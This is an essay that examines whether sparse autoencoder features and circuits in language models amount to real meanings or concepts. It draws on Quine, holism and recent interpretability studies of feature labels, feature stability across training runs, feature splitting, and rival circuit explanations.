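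Passing the tests does not support the object claim. Harding's criteria mention activations, inputs, a task and a property Z. Quine was as unwilling to accept properties as he was to accept meanings, but in Harding's formal setting Z is only a finite set of labels, and each input has a true distribution over them. Someone who believes in sets and numbers can state the criteria and run the experiments without supposing that the network, or anything else, contains a concept of a noun. A realist about inner meanings could still hold that such a concept explains why the activations pass, but would need evidence that the direction, its causes and its effects don't already explain it.

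## Whether learned features are inner meanings

A researcher using a probe starts with a property she already has in mind, such as "noun" or "mine". With a sparse autoencoder, she first extracts thousands or millions of directions from a network's activations and then tries to find out what each one is about. The resulting list of directions with short English labels looks much like Quine's museum of meanings. If each direction had exactly one meaning, counting directions would even provide something Quine found missing, a way to tell when there is one meaning and when there are two.

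### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

The obvious place to look for single meanings is in single neurons, but a neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a layer represents more things than it has numbers. It can do this if the directions overlap. Here are three directions in a space of two dimensions, spaced evenly like the spokes of a wheel:

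d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose the three directions represent coffee, tennis and chess. A text about coffee alone produces the activation (1, 0), whose dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Ignoring the negative numbers leaves only coffee, at full strength. A text about coffee and tennis produces the sum of their directions, (0.5, 0.87), and each subject scores only 0.5. If a text is about all three subjects, the directions cancel to (0, 0) and the information is lost. Two numbers can therefore represent three subjects as long as the subjects seldom occur together.

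Real layers have room for far more directions. Beckmann and Queloz explain that the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and that any one text involves only a few of the subjects a model has learned about.

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the overlap. It turns an activation h into a list of m latents and then tries to rebuild h from them:

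latents: f = ReLU(W h + b)

reconstruction: ĥ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

loss: ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

Each row of W works like the linear probe in the bridge example, except that no one specifies in advance what it should detect. ReLU replaces negative scores with zero. The reconstruction adds up the learned directions, each weighted by its latent, plus a list of numbers c that is the same for every activation. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to make the loss small over a huge collection of activations. The first part of the loss measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes nonzero latents, with strength λ, so that most of them stay at zero for any given text.

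In the toy example, let the rows of W be the three directions and let b and c be zero. The coffee activation (1, 0) then gives f = (1, 0, 0) and a perfect reconstruction. But f = (2, 1, 1) also reconstructs it perfectly, because the three directions add up to zero. With λ = 0.1, the first description has a loss of 0.1 and the second 0.4, so only the penalty on latents favours the answer "coffee". The penalty also distorts that answer slightly, since lowering the coffee latent from 1 to 0.95 reduces the total loss to 0.0975. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, describe this shrinkage and several newer designs that choose the active latents differently, for instance by keeping a fixed number for each input.

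Being able to rebuild an activation from certain latents does not show that those latents are the parts of its meaning. Grindrod (2026) uses an analogy to make this point in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*. If we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten vertical strips, many strips would be duplicates, and we could rebuild different words from shared strips, but we would learn nothing from the strips about what the words mean. Reconstruction shows that the latents' directions are useful parts of a list of numbers. The case for calling them meanings has to come from what the latents respond to and what they do.

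### How a latent gets its label

The latents of a newly trained autoencoder are numbered but not labeled. There can be millions of them, too many for researchers to review the evidence for each, so language models do most of the labeling. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) describe the standard procedure in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. Researchers collect passages on which a latent is active and ask a language model to write a label describing what the passages have in common. They then ask a language model to use the label to predict where the latent will be active in new passages. The closer the predictions are to the real activations, the higher the label's score.

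A latent with a high interpretability score may still be inactive on many passages that fit its description. For example, "harmful requests" may accurately describe ten passages that activate a latent, even if the latent is inactive on many other harmful requests. To measure this, Tian and colleagues showed a language model a latent's examples without any label, had it write new passages closely resembling them, and counted how many activated the latent. They studied a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. Of 1,347 latents with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. The new passages seem to have been fair tests, because human judges found 79% of those that failed to activate a latent indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of further real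 examples.

Most latents scored well, so the finding doesn't discredit labels in general. But a latent that misses a fifth or a half of the relevant texts might represent harmful requests and sometimes fail to detect them, or it might represent something narrower that nobody has described. The score doesn't distinguish these possibilities, and it may not even show that the network learned anything. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite experiments by Heap and colleagues in which autoencoders got similar average scores, in several settings, whether they were applied to randomised or trained language models.

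### The strong feature hypothesis

In a 2024 essay, Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, described and argued against the most ambitious view of these directions, which he called the strong feature hypothesis. It holds that everything a network computes on the way to its output takes the form of directions in activation space, and that each direction has a single meaning, which a person could understand without studying the rest of the network. If both claims were true, a long enough catalogue of labelled directions would be a complete description of the model.

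Smith contrasts this with the modest claim that networks represent *some* things as directions, which he thinks the evidence supports well. He isn't sure how many researchers would defend the strong version once they saw it written down. But he says some research plans make little sense without it, such as the proposal to list all of a model's features and check whether any are dangerous.

Even the strong hypothesis doesn't amount to the object claim. A complete catalogue could pair one direction with a bridge and another with a country without mentioning concepts. Such a catalogue would still make concepts easier to believe in, because a realist could say that the network itself separates them, with one direction for each concept.

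### The bridge, the coffee and the coffin

The best-known evidence comes from 2024, when Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz report that it was active for phrases like "the colored bridge in SF", for text in several languages, and for photographs. It reached its highest values only when the bridge was present, though it could respond weakly to similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks.

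That last result counts against the view that the direction is about big suspension bridges in general rather than the Golden Gate Bridge, provided that weak responses don't matter much. A latent for suspension bridges should respond about as strongly to the Brooklyn Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz interpret how strongly such a latent activates as roughly how much the input suggests the bridge or makes it relevant, so a weak response to another bridge needn't be a mistake. This interpretation is reasonable, but someone still has to decide how weak a response must be to be ignored.

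When Templeton and colleagues forced the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its normal maximum, Claude called itself the Golden Gate Bridge. One of the more abstract latents responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes, and strengthening it changed Claude's advice on getting to the grocery store from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge".

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested whether such results were typical by repeating the procedure on Llama 3.1, a Meta model whose autoencoders are public. They reproduced the basic findings. They began with a latent labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", which was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. When they strengthened it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. When they suppressed it, the model's description of a Swedish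 breakfast drink grown in Brazil changed from "100% Arabica coffee" to "100% natural".

Other latents were less cooperative:

- A latent labelled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin". With the latent suppressed, a sentence about a funeral continued with "casket".
- A latent labelled as being about Morocco responded to "morsel" and "morals".
- One labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" ignored the word "coffee" on its own but was active after "cup of", including in "cup of poison".
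- One labelled as being about climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

Steering could also produce an unintended result. Slightly strengthening the tennis latent changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and tennis appeared only at a higher setting.

Ronge and colleagues then took five latents from a single layer, whose labels all mentioned coffee, and wrote ten test phrases for each label. Only two of the five responded more strongly than the others to their own phrases. The wine-and-coffee latent scored 0.48 on its own phrases, while one of its neighbours scored 3.38 on them.

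Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand and used a smaller model with much smaller dictionaries, so their results don't show that the bridge latent was a fluke or how common bad labels are. They do show how a label can be mistaken for a meaning. The latent that responds to "coffin" seems to be about a string of letters, but finding this out depended on testing the label against a word that its author hadn't considered. Another such word could require a further revision. A label is therefore a hypothesis about a direction, as Lamsiyah and colleagues also say, and can't be read off the direction itself.

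### Features as concepts

Beckmann and Queloz think the good cases justify talk of concepts. They start from the idea that understanding something means grasping connections. People meet the Golden Gate Bridge as a name, a silhouette, a colour and a spot on a map, and having a concept of it lets them treat all of these as encounters with one thing. The bridge latent does something similar for Claude, and it also affects what Claude writes. They argue that the latent can be applied wrongly, because training can give an internal state a function, much as it does on Shea's account.

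On Beckmann and Queloz's account of where features come from, a model learns to distinguish the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge only if the distinction helps it predict text. They compare this with Dewey's view that ideas should be tested by their consequences. Quine followed Dewey on meaning and would have welcomed this part of the account.

The argument's implications depend on the meaning of "concept". Some philosophers use the word for an inner item that plays a certain role in thinking, and others for an abstract meaning that many thinkers can share. Beckmann and Queloz argue that a feature is a *functional analogue* of a human concept, meaning that it plays a similar role. If they are right, "Claude has a concept of the Golden Gate Bridge" can be true because Claude has a suitable direction with the right causes and effects. The network's weights already connect the various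 descriptions to that direction, so no further object is needed to unify them. Their case therefore strengthens the causal claim and the aboutness claim but does not affect the object claim.

The argument also applies only to some features. Beckmann and Queloz accept that many features will match no human concept, and that researchers still dispute whether autoencoders find the features a model actually uses.

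### Smith's objections

Smith's first objection concerns the size of a concept. "Dog" seems simple, but it could equally be a compound of all the breeds. If "greyhound" is simple too, facts about dogs don't settle whether a network should have a separate direction for greyhounds or represent them as a variation on "dog". A bigger dictionary doesn't settle it either, since one with enough latents could assign a separate latent to every text it had seen. Smith compares this to a Jorge Luis Borges story in which a character gives every number its own name, such as "the Whale", and can't understand why this is the opposite of a number system.

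A realist can reply that the correct divisions depend on the network, whatever English speakers would consider natural. A particular model might process greyhounds separately, for example. But researchers would then have to find the divisions by studying what the network does with its directions, and they couldn't assume that the autoencoder had found them. (Larger autoencoders often split the latents of smaller ones, which is part of the evidence on whether a network has one correct set of features.) The objection is therefore stronger against the idea of naturally simple meanings than against the idea of directions.

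The second objection is that a part of a program can be essential without standing for anything outside the program. For example, a program that multiplies 7 by 4 by adding 7 to a running total four times needs a counter so that it stops at the right point. When the counter reads 2, that value is not a property of the question or the answer, and it makes sense only to someone who knows how the program works. Smith sees no reason why a language model shouldn't contain such parts, and a labelling procedure that uses only texts would probably label them badly or not at all.

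The counter arguably has a content, namely that two additions are done, but this content comes from its place in the program, which is Smith's point. Borrowing from Wittgenstein, he says that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, and he doubts that this use is always the same. While studying how small models handle relative clauses, he found latents that seemed to mark nouns as singular or plural, but seemed to do something more specific on the passages that activated them most strongly.

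The third objection is that activating a feature for a concept doesn't explain how a model understands the concept. Either the feature itself understands the concept, and that understanding needs explaining in turn, or the understanding comes from somewhere else. Smith gives the example of a latent for Arabic. Saying that a model recognises Arabic "with an Arabic feature" leaves open whether it only checks for letters of the Arabic alphabet or is also sensitive to grammar.

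This regress is a problem for anyone who thinks a direction explains understanding by carrying a meaning, because something would have to read that meaning. It is much less of a problem for Beckmann and Queloz. On their account, the direction helps the model understand because of what activates it and what later layers do with it, and none of those layers has to understand anything.

Smith takes his last objection from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who attacked the assumption that whatever a system knows must be written down somewhere inside it. Dennett called knowledge that isn't written down *tacit*. A chess player working out where a knight can go may picture the board, but then she has to work out where the knight can go on the pictured board, which is the same problem again. At some point she must be disposed to make the right moves without consulting a further representation. Similarly,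 a network could produce legal knight moves through several mechanisms working together, without having a direction that represents how knights move.

Smith also discusses AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. If it prefers move A to move B because a search two hundred moves deep came out slightly better for A, a number somewhere in the program will record the preference, but there may be no part of the program that represents the *reason* for it, other than the whole search. Smith would be surprised to find a search like this inside a language model, so the example shows only that tacit knowledge is possible. But if a model does have tacit knowledge, a catalogue of directions will leave it out, and it may still be true and useful to say that the model knows how knights move.

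Smith later thought his essay had been too cautious and said the hypothesis was wrong, rather than possibly wrong. He thought the regress had probably always ruled out any version in which each feature has a single meaning. He found it more defensible to say that networks mainly compute with directions, whatever those directions mean, though he doubted this as well. He also thought that the strong view had become much less common, and that autoencoders were still useful for exploration, though not for finding a model's true variables.

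### Separable features and holism

If a direction's meaning lies in how the rest of the network uses it, the direction can't have that meaning on its own. This resembles *holism* in Grindrod's sense, the view that expressions mean what they do partly because of their relations to many other expressions. (Quine's point about the chemist's thermometer is also called holism, but it concerns evidence.) Grindrod and two colleagues argued earlier that language models fit this view. A model places words with similar meanings near each other in a space of many dimensions. Two models can use quite different spaces and still give a word the same neighbours, so the word's neighbours, not its coordinates, seem to capture its meaning.

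Autoencoders suggest a rival account, in which "king" perhaps gets its meaning from parts, such as *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*, and its closeness to "queen" is a by-product. In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the model might replace the *ferocious* part of "lion" with *cuddly*. If the activation for "bachelor" turned out to be built from *unmarried* and *man*, Quine's opponents could cite this as an empirical basis for analytic truth. Grindrod points out that Chomsky already regards the existence of analytic truths as an empirical question.

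But the latents found so far don't look much like parts of word meanings. Grindrod examines the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, which he picked because so few latents were active. Of the four that were, one responds to forms of "grow", one to words ending in "-ing", one to words that tend to precede "me" or "myself", and one to verbs about the body. The first contributes nearly all of the representation, so "growing" has hardly been broken down into anything simpler than *grow*. A random sample from a larger dictionary included latents for salt, roofs, air conditioning and aviation regulations. Since the biggest dictionaries have far more latents than a language has words, there is little pressure on them to find a small stock of basic meanings.

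Grindrod also raises an older difficulty, taken from Fodor. Suppose *colour* is part of the meaning of "red". Removing it should leave something that distinguishes red from other colours without itself involving colour, and it's hard to imagine what that could be. The problem is worse for latents because they come in degrees, and it's unclear what "king" would mean with *royal* reduced by half.

Grindrod concludes that features don't refute holism. He treats them, like words, as points whose meanings depend on their neighbours. His one condition is that features must be countable. This condition would fail if every direction were a feature, because there is always a third direction between any two. There would then be infinitely many features, and nobody could draw them as a network of separate points. He replies that there is surely no meaning halfway between salt and air conditioning, or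 between Helen Keller and Jane Goodall, whose latents lie close together in Claude.

This reply relies on intuitions about meaning that need not hold for a network trained to predict text. The argument weakens the main rival to holism in this area, but it doesn't show that a word's neighbours *make* it mean what it does. An outside cause of the kind Shea's theory requires could fix the meaning, with the pattern of neighbours as a consequence. The problem of counting features is a version of Quine's problem, because saying how many features a network has requires already knowing which differences between directions are differences in meaning.

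### Where the method stands in late 2026

Lamsiyah and colleagues review 138 studies of autoencoders on language and conclude that researchers have conflated four kinds of success. An autoencoder may recover a structure known in advance, as it can in artificial tests. A label may predict what activates a latent. A latent may be part of the mechanism the model uses. Or a latent may be useful for some task. Success of one kind doesn't guarantee any other, so a latent can help control a model even if the explanation of why it works is false.

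Lamsiyah and colleagues ask researchers to test labels on near misses, of which "coffin" is a good example. They advise trying simpler methods first for controlling a model. In one benchmark on making a model answer in a chosen language, a direction computed directly from the activations scored 84.5 and one based on an autoencoder scored 42.3, though the two methods also worked at different layers. Lamsiyah and colleagues think autoencoders are most useful when researchers don't yet know what they are looking for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a much broader survey, still lists the "ontology question" among the field's open problems.

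*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026 by Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, finds labels in another way. The title refers to a theory that a small part of what the brain processes becomes available for speech, reasoning and flexible use, while the rest runs automatically. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) describes the method, called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian records how much each output of a calculation would change if each input changed slightly. The lens averages an activation's effects on the model's eventual output over many contexts, which picks out the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize". Gurnee and colleagues claim that these representations work like the brain's workspace. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), a commentary by the neuroscientists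 Dehaene and Naccache, reports that the team found them in a band of intermediate layers.

If the claim is right, some of a model's states are closely tied to words but much of its processing isn't, which is hard to reconcile with a complete catalogue of labelled meanings. Labels for the states tied to words have a better basis than most, because they come from what the model is disposed to output rather than from an observer's summary of examples. But a researcher who knows that an activation prepares a model to output "rabbit" still has to decide whether it means rabbits or rabbit stages, just as Quine's linguist did.

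## Whether there is one correct set of features

Suppose a small network sees pictures of coloured shapes. There are three colours and three shapes, so there are nine possible pictures. The activation for each picture is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, and all six vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. If the first three entries of an activation are for red, green and blue, and the last three are for circle, square and triangle, a blue square produces

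(0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0) = (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0)

A dictionary of six directions, one for each colour and each shape, can reconstruct all nine activations exactly. A dictionary of nine directions, one for each colour-shape combination, can also do this. In the second dictionary, the blue-square direction is the sum of the blue and square directions scaled to length 1, which is (0, 0, 0.71, 0, 0.71, 0).

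| Dictionary | Reconstruction of the blue square | Sum of coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 6 directions | 1 × blue + 1 × square | 2 |
| 9 directions | 1.41 × blue-square | 1.41 |

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses an example with three colours and three shapes to explain why large dictionaries might contain compounds of simpler features. Coloured shapes can be represented with six directions, one for each colour and each shape, or with nine, one for each combination. A sparse autoencoder's loss includes a penalty on the sum of the coefficients. At a penalty strength of 0.1, the penalty for each object is 0.2 with the six directions and 0.14 with the nine, so an autoencoder with room for nine directions will tend to learn the combinations. A researcher who wants a short catalogue would choose the six. With ten colours and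 ten shapes, the choice would be between 20 directions and 100.

Other facts about the network might favour one dictionary. A picture of clear blue sky, with no shape in it, might produce (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0). The nine directions can't reconstruct this, because any sum of them contains as much colour as shape. Adding the three colours to the nine combinations makes this possible, and the penalty is still lower for the resulting twelve directions than for the original six.

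The later layers matter too. One of their units might compute the dot product with the blue direction, which is 1 for every blue shape and 0 for the rest. Or it might compute ReLU(blue + square − 1), which is 1 for a blue square and 0 for the other eight shapes. The six directions describe what the network uses if every later unit responds to a single colour or shape, while the nine describe it if every later unit responds to one combination. A network could also contain both kinds of unit.

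### Telling a poor method from a missing fact

When two runs of a method find different features, the method may simply be poor. Alternatively, the evidence so far may underdetermine the choice between them, or the choice may be indeterminate, with no right answer to find. Three checks help to tell these apart:

1. Try the method on artificial activations built from known directions. If it can't recover them, its results on a real network may be wrong for the same reason.
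2. Look for an input or an intervention for which the two sets of features predict different results. If there is one, the choice between them is an ordinary open question.
3. If they agree about every input and intervention, ask whether they still contradict each other. They may differ only as a distance in miles differs from the same distance in kilometres.

Indeterminacy is a serious possibility only if two contradictory descriptions of a network's features always predict the same results. Quine had to imagine what all the physical facts about a speaker would leave undecided, but a researcher can calculate the result of any intervention on a network that she can think of.

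### The same data from a different start

An autoencoder's training starts from random weights, which a computer generates from a number called a seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the seeds differed.

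To compare the dictionaries, Paulo and Belrose paired each latent in one with a latent in the other to make the average cosine similarity as high as possible. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They did the pairing twice, once using the weights that detect each latent and once using the directions that rebuild the activation. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the latents were shared. The figure was 30% for a dictionary of about 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B.

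Even these figures may overstate the agreement in content. In the colour example, the cosine between the blue direction and the blue-square direction is 0.71, so a threshold of 0.7 would allow "blue" to match "blue square".

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia. About 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested that some would remain unmatched no matter how many more autoencoders they trained. Many of the unmatched latents had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the nearest latent in another dictionary responded to characters inside longer words.

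An unsigned web page, *Case Study*, argues that a measuring instrument can't be valid if it gives a different result each time, and that the features may belong to the dictionary rather than to the model. This objection is decisive only if each dictionary is meant to be complete. Two photographs of a crowd, taken from random positions, show different faces, and both can be accurate. Similarly, a dictionary with a latent for legal citations doesn't contradict one without it. Ronge and colleagues point out that nobody has said precisely what a complete set of features would be. Paulo and Belrose themselves conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features a model truly uses.

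The largest experiment on this question so far, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, involved 96 autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. On average, 75% of them did. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% reappeared in no more than 5%. (Paulo and Belrose used other models, larger dictionaries and a stricter match, so the figures aren't directly comparable.)

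Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, because the unstable ones were active less often. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing the stable ones. Unstable latents also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic labels, compared with 11.3% for stable latents.

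Although the unstable directions differed from run to run, they lay in much the same region of activation space. Two directions can span a plane in many ways:

(2, 1) = 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1)

(2, 1) ≈ 2.12 × (0.71, 0.71) + 0.71 × (0.71, −0.71)

Either pair of axes can describe every point in the plane. If the activations don't cluster along particular lines, neither pair fits them much better than the other, and the choice between them may depend on the random seed.

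Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial activations with 32 entries, each the sum of eight directions from a known set of 100. Eighty of the directions were spread throughout the space, and the other twenty lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the eighty almost perfectly in every run, but the latents corresponding to the twenty reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Those twenty directions were still part of the correct answer, because the researchers had used them to build the data. The researchers partly recovered them by analyzing examples in which only one unstable latent was active, so the data contained more information about the correct answer than the autoencoders had extracted.

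This makes it risky to infer indeterminacy from disagreement between runs. But Gerasimov and colleagues caution that unstable latents in real models may not all have this origin. Nobody built a real network's activations from a set of directions. If the network's later layers respond to particular lines in a plane, those lines are better candidates for features than other lines in it. If the later layers use the whole plane without favoring any line, the different axes are only different ways of describing the plane, and the plane is the vehicle.

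When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stability disappeared, although the latents' automatic labels could still score well. The stable latents therefore seem to reflect something GPT-2 learned.

### Larger dictionaries

Increasing the size of a dictionary also changes the features. A latent in a small dictionary often splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, an effect researchers call *feature splitting*. Leask and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into three. One responded to letters, one to digits and one to base64 that encoded ordinary text.

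Leask and colleagues call a set of features *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature divides into smaller ones). To test completeness, they trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents, and added latents from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. A latent that improves the reconstruction contributes information the smaller dictionary missed, while one that makes it worse duplicates information already there.

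The test found some latents in the larger dictionaries that had no close match in the smaller ones. For example, a dictionary of 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and the closest direction in the dictionary of 768 had a cosine similarity with it of only about 0.3. Other latents in the larger dictionaries were narrower versions of old ones, or resembled several old ones, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square".

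To find out whether latents were atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary, treating the directions as activations. The second autoencoder had 2,304 *meta-latents* and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

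This is good evidence that many latents are compounds, but the meta-latents explained only about 55% of the variation in the directions, so the Einstein direction is not just the sum of its listed parts. The researchers also chose the second autoencoder's size and sparsity, and different choices might have produced different parts. Leask and colleagues say they are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend choosing a dictionary size that suits the task.

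Larger dictionaries can also make labels less reliable. Tian and colleagues found that latents in wider dictionaries respond less reliably, on average, to texts like those that normally activate them. One known cause is *feature absorption*. A latent for mathematics may stay inactive on a text about algebra because a more specific latent is already active, and using both would increase the penalty. The twelve-direction dictionary in the colour example has this problem. Its blue latent is active for the sky, but only the blue-square latent is active for a blue square. The method could therefore lead a researcher to conclude that the network doesn't represent the square as blue, although the activation's dot product with the blue direction is 1.

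### Many circuits and algorithms in one network

So far the rival descriptions have been lists of directions. Researchers also want to know which steps a network goes through to reach its output, and Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival accounts of the steps. They chose networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One had two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons, and it computed the logical function XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps, such as:

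- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

Méloux and colleagues first searched for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and found 85 perfect ones. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to label its neurons with logical operations so that the labels fitted the computation from one layer to the next. They found about 536 such labellings per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms and looking for places in the network where interventions had exactly the effects each algorithm predicted. This search found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

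Larger networks had more rival explanations. The median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network to do several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. None of the networks had exactly one labelled circuit.

It helps to see how one neuron can have two labels. Suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of the two inputs:

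| Inputs | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Read as 1 if above 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Read as 1 if above 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The neuron counts how many of its inputs are 1, so it computes "or" with the lower threshold and "and" with the higher one. Either label can fit the rest of the network if other neurons supply the distinction it ignores. The labels conflict only if the neuron must have exactly one two-valued label. Once we know that the neuron counts its inputs this way, there is nothing further to discover about its activations.

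A rival circuit can compute XOR by itself without being the part that contributes most to the output when the whole network runs. Removing or changing the neurons outside the circuit would help test this. Méloux and colleagues suggest a similar criterion, that an explanation must also give a causal reason for leaving components out. They don't think preferring the smallest circuit would be enough, since simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments. They acknowledge that their networks are tiny, but they also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, so the problem can persist in larger networks.

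### What a powerful enough map can find

Méloux and colleagues' second search used *causal abstraction*. On this account, a network implements an algorithm if the network's states can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that intervening on a state has the same effect as intervening on the matching variable. To test a proposed map, a researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies the part of the activation that is mapped to a variable from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as it would if that variable were changed in the algorithm.

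Researchers normally require these maps to be linear, so that each variable corresponds to a direction or a few directions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without some such restriction, any network can be mapped onto any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. They also tested this on language models with random weights, using the task of completing sentences such as "Ann and Tom arrived, and Tom gave the book to" with the right name. An untrained model can't do this, but with sufficiently flexible maps, every intervention gave the result expected of a model running an algorithm that solves the task.

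A flexible map can do this because, like an overly powerful probe, it can in effect compute the right answer itself instead of relying on the network to do so. It can then choose an altered activation that makes the network produce that answer.

Networks that plainly lacked an ability still passed the causal abstraction test for it, so the test is too permissive. Sutter and colleagues' theorem therefore doesn't prove that there is no fact about which algorithm a network runs. They conclude that causal abstraction needs an assumption about how networks store information, and that nobody has a principled way to decide how complex the map between a network and an algorithm may be. Requiring linear maps avoids the trivial results but may miss information that a network stores nonlinearly.

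In the same study, simpler and simpler maps were enough to match a language model perfectly with the algorithm as the model trained. This suggests a way to make progress, since how complicated a map has to be is a fact about the network's weights. Comparing trained networks with random ones also shows which results depend partly on learning.

### An intervention that takes a wrong route

Even a linear map can be misleading. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that changing an activation along a direction can have exactly the expected effect though the model doesn't normally use that direction.

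Suppose a model's activation has three numbers, (x, y, z). Both x and z are +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and y is 0 for every ordinary input. The later layers compute the score 2y + z, without using x, and the model outputs "are" if the score is positive and "is" if it is negative.

- A singular subject gives (−1, 0, −1), with a score of −1.
- A plural subject gives (1, 0, 1), with a score of 1.

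A researcher suspects that the direction w = (0.71, 0.71, 0) represents number. The singular activation lies −0.71 along w, and the plural one lies 0.71 along it. To give the singular activation the plural value, she adds 1.41 × w, which changes it from (−1, 0, −1) to (0, 1, −1). The score, 2y + z, is now 2 − 1 = 1, and the model writes "are", as she predicted. But the model normally relies on z, which isn't part of w. The singular and plural activations differ along w only because they differ in x. Adding 1.41 × w also changed y, which affects the output but had never varied before.

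She can discover the mistake by changing one variable at a time. Replacing x with its plural value leaves the score at −1, and so does replacing y, which is 0 for both singular and plural. Replacing z changes the score to 1. Two hypotheses about where the model stores grammatical number predicted the same result for the first experiment and different results for the next, so this is underdetermination that a few more interventions resolve.

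Interventions can also miss a feature that the model uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that removing such a feature may change nothing if another pathway takes over.

Some researchers have defended directions like w on practical grounds. Méloux and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues, whose method for finding directions was doubted because of results like these, replied in part that its explanations still predict and control what a model does. This is a good reason to use such a direction for steering, but it doesn't mean that the model used the direction before anyone intervened.

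### Identifiability and better training

In statistics, a quantity is *identifiable* if the data, together with stated assumptions, allow only one value for it. Méloux and colleagues apply the term to explanations. Features might be identifiable if a researcher assumes enough about how a network stores them.

Training methods can recover the correct features from artificial data, but their success depends heavily on their assumptions. Lamsiyah and colleagues report an experiment by Chen and colleagues with 128 known directions and a training method that requires groups of latents to be active at set frequencies. The method recovered every direction when the groups covered the right frequencies, but only 3.9% when they did not. An autoencoder that keeps a fixed number of latents active recovered 98.4% when that number was 20 and 23.4% when it was 50.

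Nobody knows the right settings for a real network in advance. If an assumption is true of the network, such as that later layers read colour separately from shape, the features that follow from it have a good claim to be correct. If the assumption only expresses a preference for short catalogues of features, it still yields a single answer, but only because of the researcher's preference. Quine took the same view of a linguist who prefers to match short words with whole objects.

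Other researchers have tried to make autoencoders learn the same features more often. Gerasimov and colleagues list several methods, including tying directions to typical activations, ordering the latents by importance, and training on text generated by the model. They also collected latents from many runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the ones that reappeared most often. After a little more training, this dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one.

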